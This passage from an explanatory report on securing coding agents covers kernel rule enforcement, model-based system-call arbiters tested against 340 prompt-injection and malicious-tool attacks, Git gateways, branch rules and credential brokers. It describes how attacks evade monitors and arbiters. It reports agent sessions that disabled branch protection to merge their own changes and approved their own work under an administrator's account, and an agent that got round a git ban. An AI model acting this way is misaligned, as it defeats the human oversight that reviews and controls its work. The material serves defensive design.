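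The three checks on tool calls did about as well as ActPlane when the violation was in the call itself. They caught almost none of the violations hidden in a harmless-looking file, because the forbidden action happened in a process that the tool call started. This is the study's clearest evidence for enforcing rules in the kernel.

Explaining violations to the agent mattered as much as detecting them. Without explanations, ActPlane detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent corrected its behaviour after only 31.4% of those detections. With explanations, the correction rate rose to 97.7%. An error such as "permission denied" apparently doesn't help a model much unless it also identifies the broken rule.

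Explanations also had a drawback. The full version of ActPlane mishandled 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, whereas the version without explanations mishandled one. The paper attributes 17 of the 18 errors to overly broad rules, but these can't fully explain the difference if both versions used the same rules. Perhaps an agent is more likely to abandon a legitimate action after receiving a confident message that the action was wrong.

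A language model judged the outcomes, although it had the correct label for each session and people checked a sample of its verdicts. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model. When the rule-writing agent could revise its rules after seeing the 28 violations it had missed, the new rules corrected 26 of them. That is encouraging for a team that maintains its rules, but it doesn't predict how well the first version of a rule will handle a new violation.

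Two other tests went beyond recorded sessions. On 21 coding tasks, chosen because they contained rules ActPlane could enforce, scores for following the user's request rose by 9.9 points and compliance scores by 2.8. On 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent into doing harm, the number of unsafe outcomes fell from 106 to 28. However, the requests in this second test often named the dangerous action, and a model wrote the rules after reading the request. The model would have had much less information for writing rules if the danger had been in a hostile package. The rules also blocked an action in 16% of the tasks that would have been safe without them.

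### What ActPlane costs and leaves out

With 32 rules, replayed agent sessions took 1.9% longer and building the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. Opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, but an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so few users would notice. No rules were broken during these measurements, so the figures leave out the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

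By design, ActPlane covers only 45% of the policies in the study. It doesn't inspect the contents of files, so it can't enforce a coding style or detect a password in a comment. A rule that names one program doesn't cover another program that does the same thing, although the engine still receives the other program's file and network requests.

Some of the 28 unsafe outcomes happened inside other services, for example through an upload or a database change. The kernel could observe the agent's connection to the service but not what the service did with the request. Controlling these effects requires a check at the service.

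### How AgentBouncer uses a model to judge system calls

ActPlane still depends on somebody writing the right rule in advance. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge unfamiliar system calls as they happen. One example is a malicious tool that claims to check whether a code change is well formed. It performs the check, and the tool call and its output look completely normal, but it also deletes a system file that stores group passwords.

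AgentBouncer handles such a deletion in four stages:

1. **Intercept the request.** A seccomp filter pauses each relevant system call and passes it to AgentBouncer before the kernel carries it out. AgentBouncer reduces the call to an operation, a target and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It sends network traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, because the system call alone would give only an address and a port.
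2. **Look it up in a fixed profile.** The profile contains 60 patterns for things that nearly every task needs, such as running standard system programs. AgentBouncer allows a matching request immediately. Users can also add patterns that it must refuse.
3. **Look for an earlier decision.** If the model has already judged the same request in this session, AgentBouncer reuses the answer. The model can also extend an approval to a whole folder, so that a test run doesn't need a new decision for every temporary file. AgentBouncer deletes these decisions at the end of the session.
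4. **Ask the model.** The arbiter, a separate call to a language model, receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the request. It judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe.

The arbiter refuses unsafe requests even if they seem necessary. If a request is probably safe but its purpose is unclear, the arbiter requires greater confidence that it is safe before allowing it. In the example, deleting the password file is both dangerous and unrelated to checking a code change, so AgentBouncer refuses it. The tool gets an ordinary permission error, and the agent gets a note about the refusal and can continue.

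The second and third stages make this practical. A typical task produced 28,167 requests, and AgentBouncer sent only 7.8 of them to the model. Joos and Pradel calculate that without these stages, the model would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about $13 per task.

### Testing AgentBouncer on 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or deleting system files, with real software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They delivered each goal in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks: through an instruction in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the computer, and hostile code in the project. They also ran the repairs without any attack to measure how much each defence interfered with normal work.

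| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules on tool calls | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Llama Guard: model checks the initial prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% |
| Llama Guard: model checks each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| Drift: model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| AgentSentinel: model reviews events after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% |
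| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed profile alone | 0% | 8.24% |

AgentBouncer cut the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59% and left the agent about as useful as before. The agent's slightly higher repair rate is probably due to chance, since nothing in the design would make it better at repairs. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds to a task that took about a minute without it, and less than half a cent in model costs. It refused at least one request in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result, because programs can often continue without a file they can't access.

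The last row is weak evidence that fixed rules make an agent useless, because the profile contained no permission to change the project. Every coding agent needs that permission, and the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex grant it by default. The experiment shows that AgentBouncer beats checks on tool calls, but not how much it adds to an ordinary sandbox of this kind, because Joos and Pradel didn't compare it with one. Such a sandbox would probably have stopped many of the same attacks without using a model, including attempts to delete system files or contact an unknown server.

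### The attacks that succeeded

Of the 340 attacks, 36 succeeded. In most of these, the goal was only one step of a larger attack, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The request didn't look dangerous on its own, so the arbiter allowed it. In practice, some of these attacks would do no harm unless the attacker also completed a later step, which AgentBouncer would check separately.

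Other failures were more serious. In five cases, the attack wrote malicious code to a shell start-up file, so the code would run the next time the developer opened a terminal. The arbiter received the file's path but not the text being written, so it couldn't distinguish an ordinary setting from an attack. Showing it the text might help. In two more cases, the arbiter had earlier approved a harmless request and extended the approval to a folder that also contained the attacker's target. Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of remembered decisions applies here, although two failures in 340 attacks seem acceptable given that reusing approvals avoids thousands of model calls.

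The rest of the problem comes from using a model as the arbiter. AgentBouncer doesn't show the arbiter tool output, which removes one route for hostile instructions. But the arbiter still receives the task, the tool call and the agent's explanation, all of which an attacker may have influenced. Attacks succeeded 14.12% of the time when the task contained text that justified them and 7.06% of the time when it didn't. That text was aimed at the agent, and an attacker who knew about the arbiter could write text to persuade it too, and might succeed more often.

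The arbiter therefore can't meet Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor, that people can analyse it completely. The part that intercepts system calls comes much closer to meeting the other two. In the experiment, it covered every tool that ran in the agent's container, and it ran outside that container, where the tools couldn't change it. A team could put its firm rules in the fixed profile, where no text can override them, and leave only the uncertain cases to the model. The web shop's agent never needs the customer records to repair a discount, so the team has no reason to let a model decide whether to allow access to them.

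The tests also used only one coding agent and a fixed set of attacks. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and arbiter, the share of successful attacks fell to 7.65%, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. Joos and Pradel had not released their code when they published the paper, and outside researchers will need that code to test attacks that adapt to the arbiter.

### Blocking an action and detecting it afterwards

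AgentSentinel, the closest alternative in the comparison, also monitors what happens while a tool runs, but it lets each event happen before using a model to check it, then ends the process if the model flags it. In the malicious tool example, it correctly identified the deletion as an attack, but only after the file had been deleted.

This happened in 24 of the 340 attacks. In another 37, AgentSentinel stopped the attack after it had done part of its damage, for example after the attacker's server had received the beginning of a message. An attacker could exploit the delay by choosing goals that need only one quick action.

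Timing explains only part of the gap between the two systems. Late reactions account for roughly a fifth of the about 115 attacks that AgentSentinel failed to stop. Much of the rest came from missing information. AgentSentinel couldn't read the address or contents of web requests, and it approved the connection in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. It also didn't monitor certain events, such as one program stopping another. If it had blocked actions in advance with the same information, it would still have let most of these attacks through.

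Blocking makes the program wait for each decision. AgentBouncer's arbiter takes about 3.3 seconds, which would be too slow if the system used it often. AgentBouncer was still much faster than AgentSentinel in this comparison, because it reused decisions while AgentSentinel made an average of 63.7 model calls per task. Refusing one system call also does less damage than ending a process. When AgentSentinel stopped something harmless, the whole tool call failed and the agent had to try again.

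A late reaction matters less when someone can undo the action. If the agent's files are in a staging system such as YoloFS, a monitor can report a bad deletion a minute later and the user loses nothing. But if the monitor reports a stolen password a minute later, the team can only replace it. For the web shop, the team could accept a warning after a strange change to the project's own files, but it should block connections to unknown servers and access to customer records before they happen.

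## Why does Git need rules of its own?

A sandbox can stop Git from changing a file or contacting a server, but it can't distinguish a push that shares a draft from one that releases new code to the web shop's customers, because both run the same program and connect to the same address. The pushes differ in which branch they change and what the team has set up to happen afterwards.

### Commits, branches, remotes and pushes

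A commit records the state of the project's files at one moment, with a message, an author and a link to the commit before it. A branch is a name for a line of commits. Most projects have a main branch for finished code, and developers create other branches to work on changes without affecting the main one. Merging a branch adds its changes to another branch.

A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. A push sends new commits to the remote, with a request to move a branch forward to the latest one. A force push includes a request to move the branch even if that removes commits already there, which may be a colleague's work.

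### One program with four roles

When an agent switches branches, Git changes the files in the project folder to match, and each commit adds data to a hidden folder called `.git`. A file rule can make `.git` read-only, as Codex's sandbox does, but then the agent can't commit inside the sandbox.

Git also starts other programs. Git's manual defines a hook as a program that Git runs at a certain point in its work, such as before a commit. Some configuration variables also make Git execute arbitrary commands, according to GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022). A checker that approves a harmless-looking Git command may therefore also approve a program that the command doesn't mention.

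Git's developers accept this because they trust the files in `.git`. A developer quoted in Barbosa's *Git vulnerability* explains that ordinary file permissions should protect those files and that cloning a repository doesn't copy its hooks or settings. This assumption fails when an agent can write to `.git` under the user's account. A hook planted there could run later, when the user commits outside the sandbox.

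Teams also use hooks as checks, for example to refuse a commit that contains a password. But the person committing can skip some of these hooks, so those work only as reminders. That person can't bypass hooks that run on the server when a push arrives.

Git uses the same server to download code and to publish it. A proxy that has only the hostname can't allow one and block the other, and even a proxy that decrypts the traffic has to interpret Git's protocol to find out which branch a push would change. Forbidding the `git` command isn't enough either. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, mention reports of agents that responded to such a ban by using Git through a programming library.

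Finally, a push can trigger a deployment that the agent never requests, as in step 7 of the discount fix.

### Operations by consequence

A team can write simpler rules if it sorts Git operations by what happens when one goes wrong:

| Consequence | Examples | Where a check can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Local and reversible | Commit a change, create a branch | In the harness or sandbox, usually without asking anybody |
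| Local and destructive | Discard uncommitted edits, delete the history | In the harness, with file snapshots as a fallback |
| Published | Push a draft branch, force push over a colleague's commits | At a gateway on the developer's side, or at the hosting service |
| Published with automatic deployment | Push or merge to the branch that the pipeline releases | At the hosting service, with a person's approval |

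The commit in step 5 of the discount fix needs little control, as long as the agent can't change the hooks that run when it commits. If the commit is wrong, the developer can move the branch back, and Git normally keeps the earlier commits.

Git usually has no copy of uncommitted edits to restore if an agent discards them. A file rule can't block the command that discards them without also blocking branch switches, which legitimately overwrite the same files. A check on the command's text can recognise its usual forms, and snapshots such as those in YoloFS can restore edits lost when the check misses one.

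Once the agent publishes a commit, colleagues may download it within seconds, and any password in it stays in every copy. The hosting service can refuse the push, but only a check on the developer's side can stop the contents from reaching the hosting company in the first place. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends making the push a separate step that a person owns, and cautions that pushing automatically at the end of a session can publish secrets or unfinished work. It also notes that Git's standard view of changes leaves out those already prepared for the commit and never shows the contents of new files. A developer who relies on that view could approve a push without seeing everything in it.

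For deployment, the hosting service has the most useful information, because it receives the branch name and stores the approvals. But the pipeline definition, which sets which branches start a release, is often a file in the same repository. A push that changes this file can turn ordinary publishing into a deployment.

### Terok's substitute remote

Terok is an open-source environment for coding agents, built at two German research institutes. Vyskočil and colleagues designed it for agents that work without step-by-step approval. They treat the model, any instructions injected into it and the code it writes as untrusted. Terok runs each task in its own container behind a firewall and keeps credentials outside the container.

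The Git gateway, which its designers call a "delayed proxy", gives the agent a substitute for the real repository:

1. Before the container starts, Terok copies the real repository into a gateway repository on the developer's machine.
2. Inside the container, Git's remote is the gateway. The agent commits, creates branches and pushes as it normally would.
3. The agent's commits wait in the gateway.
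4. The developer inspects the result and chooses which commits or files to forward to the real repository.
5. The developer also decides when to copy colleagues' new work into the gateway, where the agent can fetch it.

With this arrangement, the agent in the web shop can complete its push without starting the pipeline. The developer then reviews the discount fix and pushes it from outside the container. Even if the agent made 20 small commits, the developer can check the outcome once instead of approving 20 commands.

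The gateway hides the real repository, including any branch that Terok hasn't copied, and the agent doesn't receive the repository's credential. Git adds another protection, because commits that the developer fetches from the gateway arrive without any hooks or settings from the container. This doesn't cover the project's files, so running the agent's tests outside the container would still run the agent's code there. Terok puts "dangerous" in the name of the folder that holds the agent's files, as a reminder of what it may contain.

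The delay applies in both directions. If a colleague changes the discount code while the agent is working, the agent continues with the old version until someone updates the gateway. Terok's *Git Gate and Security Modes* describes a check that runs every five minutes by default and notifies the developer when the gateway is missing new commits. Pull requests and issues don't pass through the gateway, although Vyskočil and colleagues hope to add them.

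### When the gateway is not a barrier

The gateway only sets where Git pushes by default. Terok's *Concepts* describes it as "not a hard barrier", because an agent could try to contact the real server directly. The firewall has to block that route, and any key available to the agent must lack write access to the real repository. Terok can make a key available for downloading private code, and its documentation warns that a key with write access would let the agent bypass the gateway when pushing.

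The protection also depends on the mode. In gatekeeping mode, the agent pushes to the gateway. In online mode, it pushes directly to the hosting service, and the gateway only speeds up the first download. *Concepts* calls gatekeeping mode the default, but the sample project file in Terok's user guide selects online mode. A developer who copies the sample would run the gateway without a review step.

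Even if everything is set up correctly, safety still depends on the developer's review. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that checking the changes is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent is hiding something. They present a design and working software, but no experiment measuring how many harmful changes reviewers catch.

Reviewing only the final result can also miss data left in earlier commits. Suppose the web shop's agent commits a customer list by mistake and deletes it in the next commit. Comparing the project before and after the task shows no customer list, but forwarding the whole branch publishes both commits, including the one that contains the list. The developer can avoid this by forwarding the final state as a single new commit.

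### Rules on the hosting service

A push is a request to change a branch stored on the server. The server applies its rules when the request arrives, whether it came from Git in the terminal, a programming library, an editor or a script. Software on the laptop has no other way to change that branch, so a server rule can check every change it tries to make there, which is called complete mediation.

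GitHub introduced such rules to prevent accidents. Its announcement, *Protected branches and required status checks*, begins with how easily someone can force push to the wrong branch and overwrite another person's changes. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, protecting a branch now blocks force pushes and deletion by default, and administrators can add further requirements. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes more rules, some of which apply to particular files:

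| Rule | What it enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | No force pushes and no deletion | Other branches, and by default anyone with administrator rights |
| Required review | A set number of approvals before a merge | Whether a person made the decision behind each approval |
| Required status check | A successful, skipped or neutral result from a named check before a merge | Who reported the result, unless the team ties the check to one app |
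| Restricted file paths | No push that changes the listed files, on any branch | Accounts that may bypass the rule |
| Required reviewers for certain files | Approval from a chosen team before a merge | Changes on branches that the rule doesn't cover |

Review settings matter because code can change after someone approves it. GitHub can dismiss an approval when a later push alters the proposed change, and recommends this for teams worried about someone adding unapproved content to an approved pull request. It can also require approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person to push.

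The last two rules in the table protect pipeline files in different ways. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) gives an example of a rule that blocks every push that changes a file in GitHub's workflow folder, except pushes from one privileged role. This keeps a blocked change to the pipeline definition out of the repository. A rule that requires reviewers applies only at the merge, and by then a pipeline that runs on draft branches may already have used the new definition. But it interferes less with ordinary work, because the agent can still propose a change for the release team to approve.

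Not every team can use both. GitHub's *About rulesets* says that push rules are available only for private and internal repositories on the paid Team plan, and required reviewers for certain files need an organisation with teams. Since August 2026, teams have also been able to exempt chosen paths from a push rule instead of relaxing it everywhere. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) describes this feature as a public preview.

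Credentials can also limit which repositories an agent can push to. Terok creates a separate key for each project, and the developer can register it with the hosting service as a deploy key, which works for only one repository. An agent with only this key can't push to the developer's other projects, but it could if it also had access to the developer's ordinary login. The key doesn't restrict the agent to one branch, so the team still needs branch rules.

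### An agent with an administrator's account

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports what happened when agents worked under such rules at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji is the technical lead of its three-person engineering team and ran many Claude Code sessions through a personal GitHub account with administrator rights. The study covers 786 merged pull requests from July to October 2026 and combines GitHub's records with saved session transcripts.

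The team required a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's before any merge into the main or production branch. From 3 October to the end of the study, all 263 merges into main, excluding automated library updates, met both conditions on the exact version merged. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of those, the change also carried an agent marker, so an agent had helped write it and an agent had approved it, although GitHub's record looked like an agreement between two people.

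Some of these 71 approvals passed on a decision that Manji had made, and others left the decision to the session. Nobody recorded which were which, so we don't know how many lacked a human decision. The server correctly enforced a rule about accounts, but the team had wanted a rule about people.

Before 3 October, agent sessions had also changed the rules. On 25 September, one session lifted the rules for administrators, and it and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rules about two hours later. In the week from 28 September, 17 merges into protected branches lacked the required evidence, 16 of them under a recorded emergency procedure. Every change to branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. The agents held a credential that let them switch off the check on their own work, which violates Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement.

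Branches outside the rules had no such check. On 14 October an agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected branches in 58 seconds. Six had approvals for an earlier version, and their tests started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. The merges broke no rule, and the combined change received a new approval and passed a test before it reached main.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people change the protection settings. Separate accounts aren't enough on GitHub, because an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. The team therefore has to require approval from code owners, the people responsible for particular files, and keep agents off the list of owners. Bashi AI hadn't yet tried this when the paper appeared. The paper covers one small company and was written by the person who directed the agents, so the proportions may not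 apply elsewhere. But any team that lends agents an administrator's account could have the same problem.

### What reviewers actually check

Even a genuine human approval may not mean that someone read the whole change. Of the two engineers Manji surveyed, one usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line", and relied on review agents to read the code, run the tests and draft comments. A diff lists the lines a change adds and removes. Both said their reviews mattered when they tested the change against something outside the diff. In one case, an engineer found that a test that had passed in the pipeline failed in three of five runs on a local machine.

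The engineer also approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a related fault. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead, because GitHub can then block the merge.

Larger studies suggest that review of agents' code is inconsistent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. More rounds don't necessarily mean closer inspection, because people often guide the agent instead of examining the code independently, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026).

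The volume of changes makes careful reading harder. Anthropic says its merges per day grew more than tenfold. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents will replace human inspection. It proposes that every merge first go through mandatory review by agents that have their own signed identities and can approve or block it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents already both write and review some public pull requests, although people may have reviewed some of the same changes.

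An agent reviewer can read every line of every change, which at least one of the engineers at Bashi AI did not do. But a hostile instruction in the code can reach both the agent that writes a change and the agent that reviews it, and Vyskočil and colleagues warn that someone who can trick one agent might trick two. A team can reduce this risk by letting the agent reviewer block a merge but not give the required approval. Then, if the reviewer is deceived and fails to block a harmful change, a person still has to approve it.

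That person needs to spend time where a mistake would do the most harm. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found proposals to order reviews by risk in 14 of the documents it examined, and one vendor, Harness, already groups the changes in a pull request by risk. In the web shop, the reviewer would start with the pipeline definition and the code that calculates prices, and test the discount fix on a few real orders before reading the rest.

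## How can an agent use a secret without being able to read it?

To push the discount fix or open a pull request, the web shop's agent has to present a credential to GitHub. The simplest way is to let its commands use the developer's own login, but then the agent can also read the credential, copy it and send it elsewhere. A credential broker is a separate program that avoids this by holding the secret and adding it to a request after the request leaves the agent's sandbox.

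### Where secrets lie

SSH keys, GitHub tokens, cloud logins and package-registry tokens are among the credentials that coding agents inherit from developers, according to Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*. Developers' machines usually hold or obtain such secrets in one of these ways:

| Place | Example | How a program gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | An API key that the shell sets when it starts | It receives a copy at start-up |
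| Configuration files | A database password in the project's `.env` file | It reads the file |
| Command-line logins | A saved session of GitHub's or a cloud provider's tool | It runs the tool or reads the saved token |
| Key agents | A program that holds SSH keys and signs with them | It asks for a signature but can't read the key |
| Cloud metadata services | An address inside a cloud machine that issues the machine's credentials | It sends a web request |

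An audit described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, found credentials in shell start-up files, in `.env` files and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

The agent's commands run under the developer's account and inherit the developer's environment variables, so they automatically have access to most of the developer's credentials. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "ambient authority" in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, because a program has access without anyone granting it a particular credential. This is convenient because Git can push without asking for a password, but the test runner and every package the tests load get the same access.

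Most of these credentials are also bearer secrets, which a server accepts from anyone who presents them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a server receiving an API key can't tell the intended agent from a compromised program. In 2025, malicious versions of the build tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan notes that the malware searched for secrets using AI command-line tools already installed on those machines.

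### How one secret becomes many copies

Suppose the web shop's tests fail because they can't connect to the database. The agent opens `.env` to check the address, and the password is on the next line. The password then goes to the model provider with the next prompt and into the session transcript. The model may also copy it into a test file, which the agent commits and pushes.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace how secrets spread through conversation histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. Because these systems are designed to keep information, a team can't be sure it has deleted every copy of a leaked secret and has to replace it.

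An agent can also receive a secret without opening the file that contains it. The harness gives the model whatever a command prints, so a debugging line that prints a key to check that it loaded can put the key in the prompt. Tools that scan repositories for secrets won't find this leak. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that secrets can leak through temporary output that nobody saves in a form a scanner could examine.

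### What researchers have measured

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed research count in their study of skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on the SkillsMP marketplace. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials, ran the suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, and had three reviewers classify the results.

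The researchers found that 520 skills (3.1%) exposed credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 maliciously. Printing or logging a secret accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 accidental flaws. In tests, they could exploit the leaks in 466 of the 520 skills, usually during ordinary use. Deleting a secret from the original repository often didn't help, because more than 50 independent copies of the affected repositories still contained secrets.

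The 3.1% is a share of published skills, not of working sessions, and a skill nobody installs counts as much as a popular one. The study also covers skills for all kinds of agents. It may have missed some leaks because the keyword search excluded about half the sample before any skill ran. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* reports a lack of benchmarks for leakage under realistic development conditions, so the rate for everyday coding sessions is still unknown.

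Counts of exposed secrets can also overstate the number that work. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

### Taking away secrets the task doesn't need

The easiest protection is to start the agent without credentials it doesn't need. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* uses a small script to remove inherited environment variables for AWS, GitHub and Anthropic credentials before the agent starts. cplt does something similar by default.

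Anthropic lets Claude Code users list credential files and environment variables to withhold from sandboxed commands. Users need a separate permission rule to stop the built-in file tools from reading those files.

The agent can repair the discount calculation without a cloud login, so the web shop loses nothing by removing the login. Publishing the repair requires access to GitHub, and a broker is useful for that step.

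### A request through a credential broker

Suppose the agent wants to open a pull request with the discount fix. A broker with every useful check would handle the request like this:

1. The agent's command prepares a request to GitHub with a placeholder where the token should be.
2. The request goes to the broker, which runs outside the sandbox and decrypts it. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a temporary certificate created for this purpose.
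3. The broker checks the destination. It adds the GitHub token only to requests for approved GitHub domains.
4. The broker checks the operation. It could allow a new pull request in the shop's repository and refuse a request to delete the repository.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection.
6. It removes any secret from GitHub's reply before passing the reply to the agent.

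The last step matters because some servers repeat what they receive, and the reply to a login usually contains a new token.

In Terok's design from August 2026, a vault outside the agent's container stores the secrets, encrypted using the computer's security chip if it has one. A proxy adds them to the container's outgoing traffic. The firewall separately checks where that traffic goes, and the Git gateway holds pushes for review. Vyskočil and colleagues describe no check on other operations and no filter on replies.

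They point out that the harness needs a key to contact the model provider, which is awkward because the vault has to hide that key from the harness. They cite an attack on the LiteLLM software in March 2026 that tried to steal such keys.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar broker for Docker's sandboxes. The agent gets a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. A proxy on the developer's computer matches the request's domain to a service and overwrites the credential header with the real value. That value is normally stored in the operating system's keychain, but the proxy can also fetch it from a password manager when needed. On a Linux machine without a keychain, Docker stores it in a file protected only by file permissions.

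Docker's proxy adds secrets to requests according to their domain. Once the developer stores a GitHub token, the proxy adds it to requests for six GitHub domains, whether the agent is reading an issue or deleting a repository. When the developer signs in through OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access to an account, the proxy replaces the token in the reply with a placeholder. Docker's configuration packages, called kits, can turn this replacement off. With third-party agents, logging in inside the sandbox leaves the real token there.

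Claude Code's web version checks the Git operation before using the secret. Its Git client holds a limited credential for a Git proxy. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the proxy verifies this credential and the contents of the request, for example whether the push goes to the configured branch. It attaches the GitHub token only if these checks pass. In the web shop, the proxy would attach the token to a push to the draft branch but not to main.

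SSH needs a different method because the client proves its identity with a signature instead of sending the key. Docker forwards the developer's key agent into the sandbox. Processes there can't copy the key, but any of them can request a signature. In *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), the broker performs the SSH action and gives the coding agent permission for that narrow action only. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

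Kenney and colleagues tested whether their own company's broker could hide a credential from the code using it. Code in the sandbox could make an authenticated request to GitHub, but it found no token in its environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request it had prepared. No token reached three websites that send back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the researchers didn't test redirects or an approved server under an attacker's control. Separately, the broker put a key in the wrong part of a request, which made the request fail but leaked nothing.

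### Credentials that expire

A broker can limit the damage further by using a new credential for each task. To get one, it has to prove its own identity, preferably without another long-lived password. It can do this with a workload identity, which identifies a running program instead of a person.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes how this works with SPIFFE, a standard for naming programs and proving which one is connecting. The program gets a signed identity document and exchanges it for access to another system. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret store, has accepted these documents directly since version 1.21. An agent that makes the exchange can read any secret the store returns, so the web shop should give this identity to the broker rather than to the agent.

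To see what the limits achieve, compare a lasting administrator token with a hypothetical token that works for ten minutes and only for the shop's repository:

| Situation | Lasting administrator token | Ten-minute token for one repository |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confuses two projects | It can change either of them | GitHub refuses access to the wrong one |
| The agent tries to change branch protection | The token permits it | The token doesn't permit it |
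| A stranger finds the token in a log the next day | It works from any computer | It has expired |
| An attacker uses the token at once | The attacker can reach every project | The attacker can reach the shop's repository for up to ten minutes |
| The task ends | Somebody has to cancel the token | The token expires by itself |
| The task takes an hour | Nothing changes | The broker has to issue more tokens |

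The resource limit matters as much as the expiry. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue in a public repository made an agent read private repositories through GitHub's MCP server and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent used a single token that gave access to every repository the user could access. Limiting the token to the public repository would have stopped the agent from reading the private ones, whereas a ten-minute expiry wouldn't have helped because the agent was already working when it read the issue.

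Neither a deploy key nor the narrower token limits the agent to one branch, so the team still needs a branch check in the broker or branch rules in GitHub.

Ganesan proposes a more precise limit called a mandate, which the developer signs with a passkey, a login key held on a personal device. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. Each agent has a separate key for each service, held in secure hardware. The service ties its access tokens to that key, so a stolen token doesn't work without it. An agent can give another agent only part of its own authority.

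This design would address several problems, but Ganesan hasn't fully implemented it, and services would have to verify the mandates to get the full benefit. Older methods are still common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

### The confused deputy

Hiding a token from the agent doesn't reduce the token's permissions. If an injected instruction tells the agent to close every issue in the shop's repository, a broker that checks only the domain will add the token to each request.

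Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

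Hardy's remedy was to attach permission to the request. A user who names an output file would also have to supply permission to write to it. For the web shop, the broker should use a permission issued for the discount fix, limited to one repository and one branch, instead of the developer's general authority. An agent following a hostile instruction could still misuse that permission, but it couldn't use the rest of the developer's authority.

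Kenney and colleagues rated risks with and without a broker on a scale up to 25. With a broker, their rating fell from 25 to 4 for secrets pasted into prompts and from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, but only from 20 to 15 for credentials with too much authority. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements about their own type of product, not measurements, though it makes sense that a broker would help least when the credential itself permits too much.

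### Controlling which data a tool call carries

An agent or tool can also misuse permitted access to send out other data. Liu's experiments showed that a gateway can let a secret through as an ordinary argument to an allowed tool. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) examines an MCP tool that does its job but contains hidden code. The publisher's signature proves who released the tool, but not what the tool does with the data.

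Suppose the web shop uses a tool that sends scanned invoices to an outside text-recognition service. Hidden code in the tool could save a customer list from an earlier call and add it to the next invoice. A network filter would allow the request because the service is a permitted destination. Aun and colleagues tried this kind of attack against Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits the files and servers that a tool can reach. In its strongest configuration, MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted server but missed the hidden data in every trial.

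Their alternative, germline execution, controls what data the tool's code receives. The team labels each item and decides which labels each destination may receive. An item may go to a destination only if the destination may receive all of the item's labels. In the example, the invoice is labeled "finance", the customer list is labeled "customers", and the service may receive only "finance", so it can receive the invoice but not the customer list.

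A call that involves both items works like this:

1. The system keeps a clean process, called the germline, which has loaded the tool but never received any user data.
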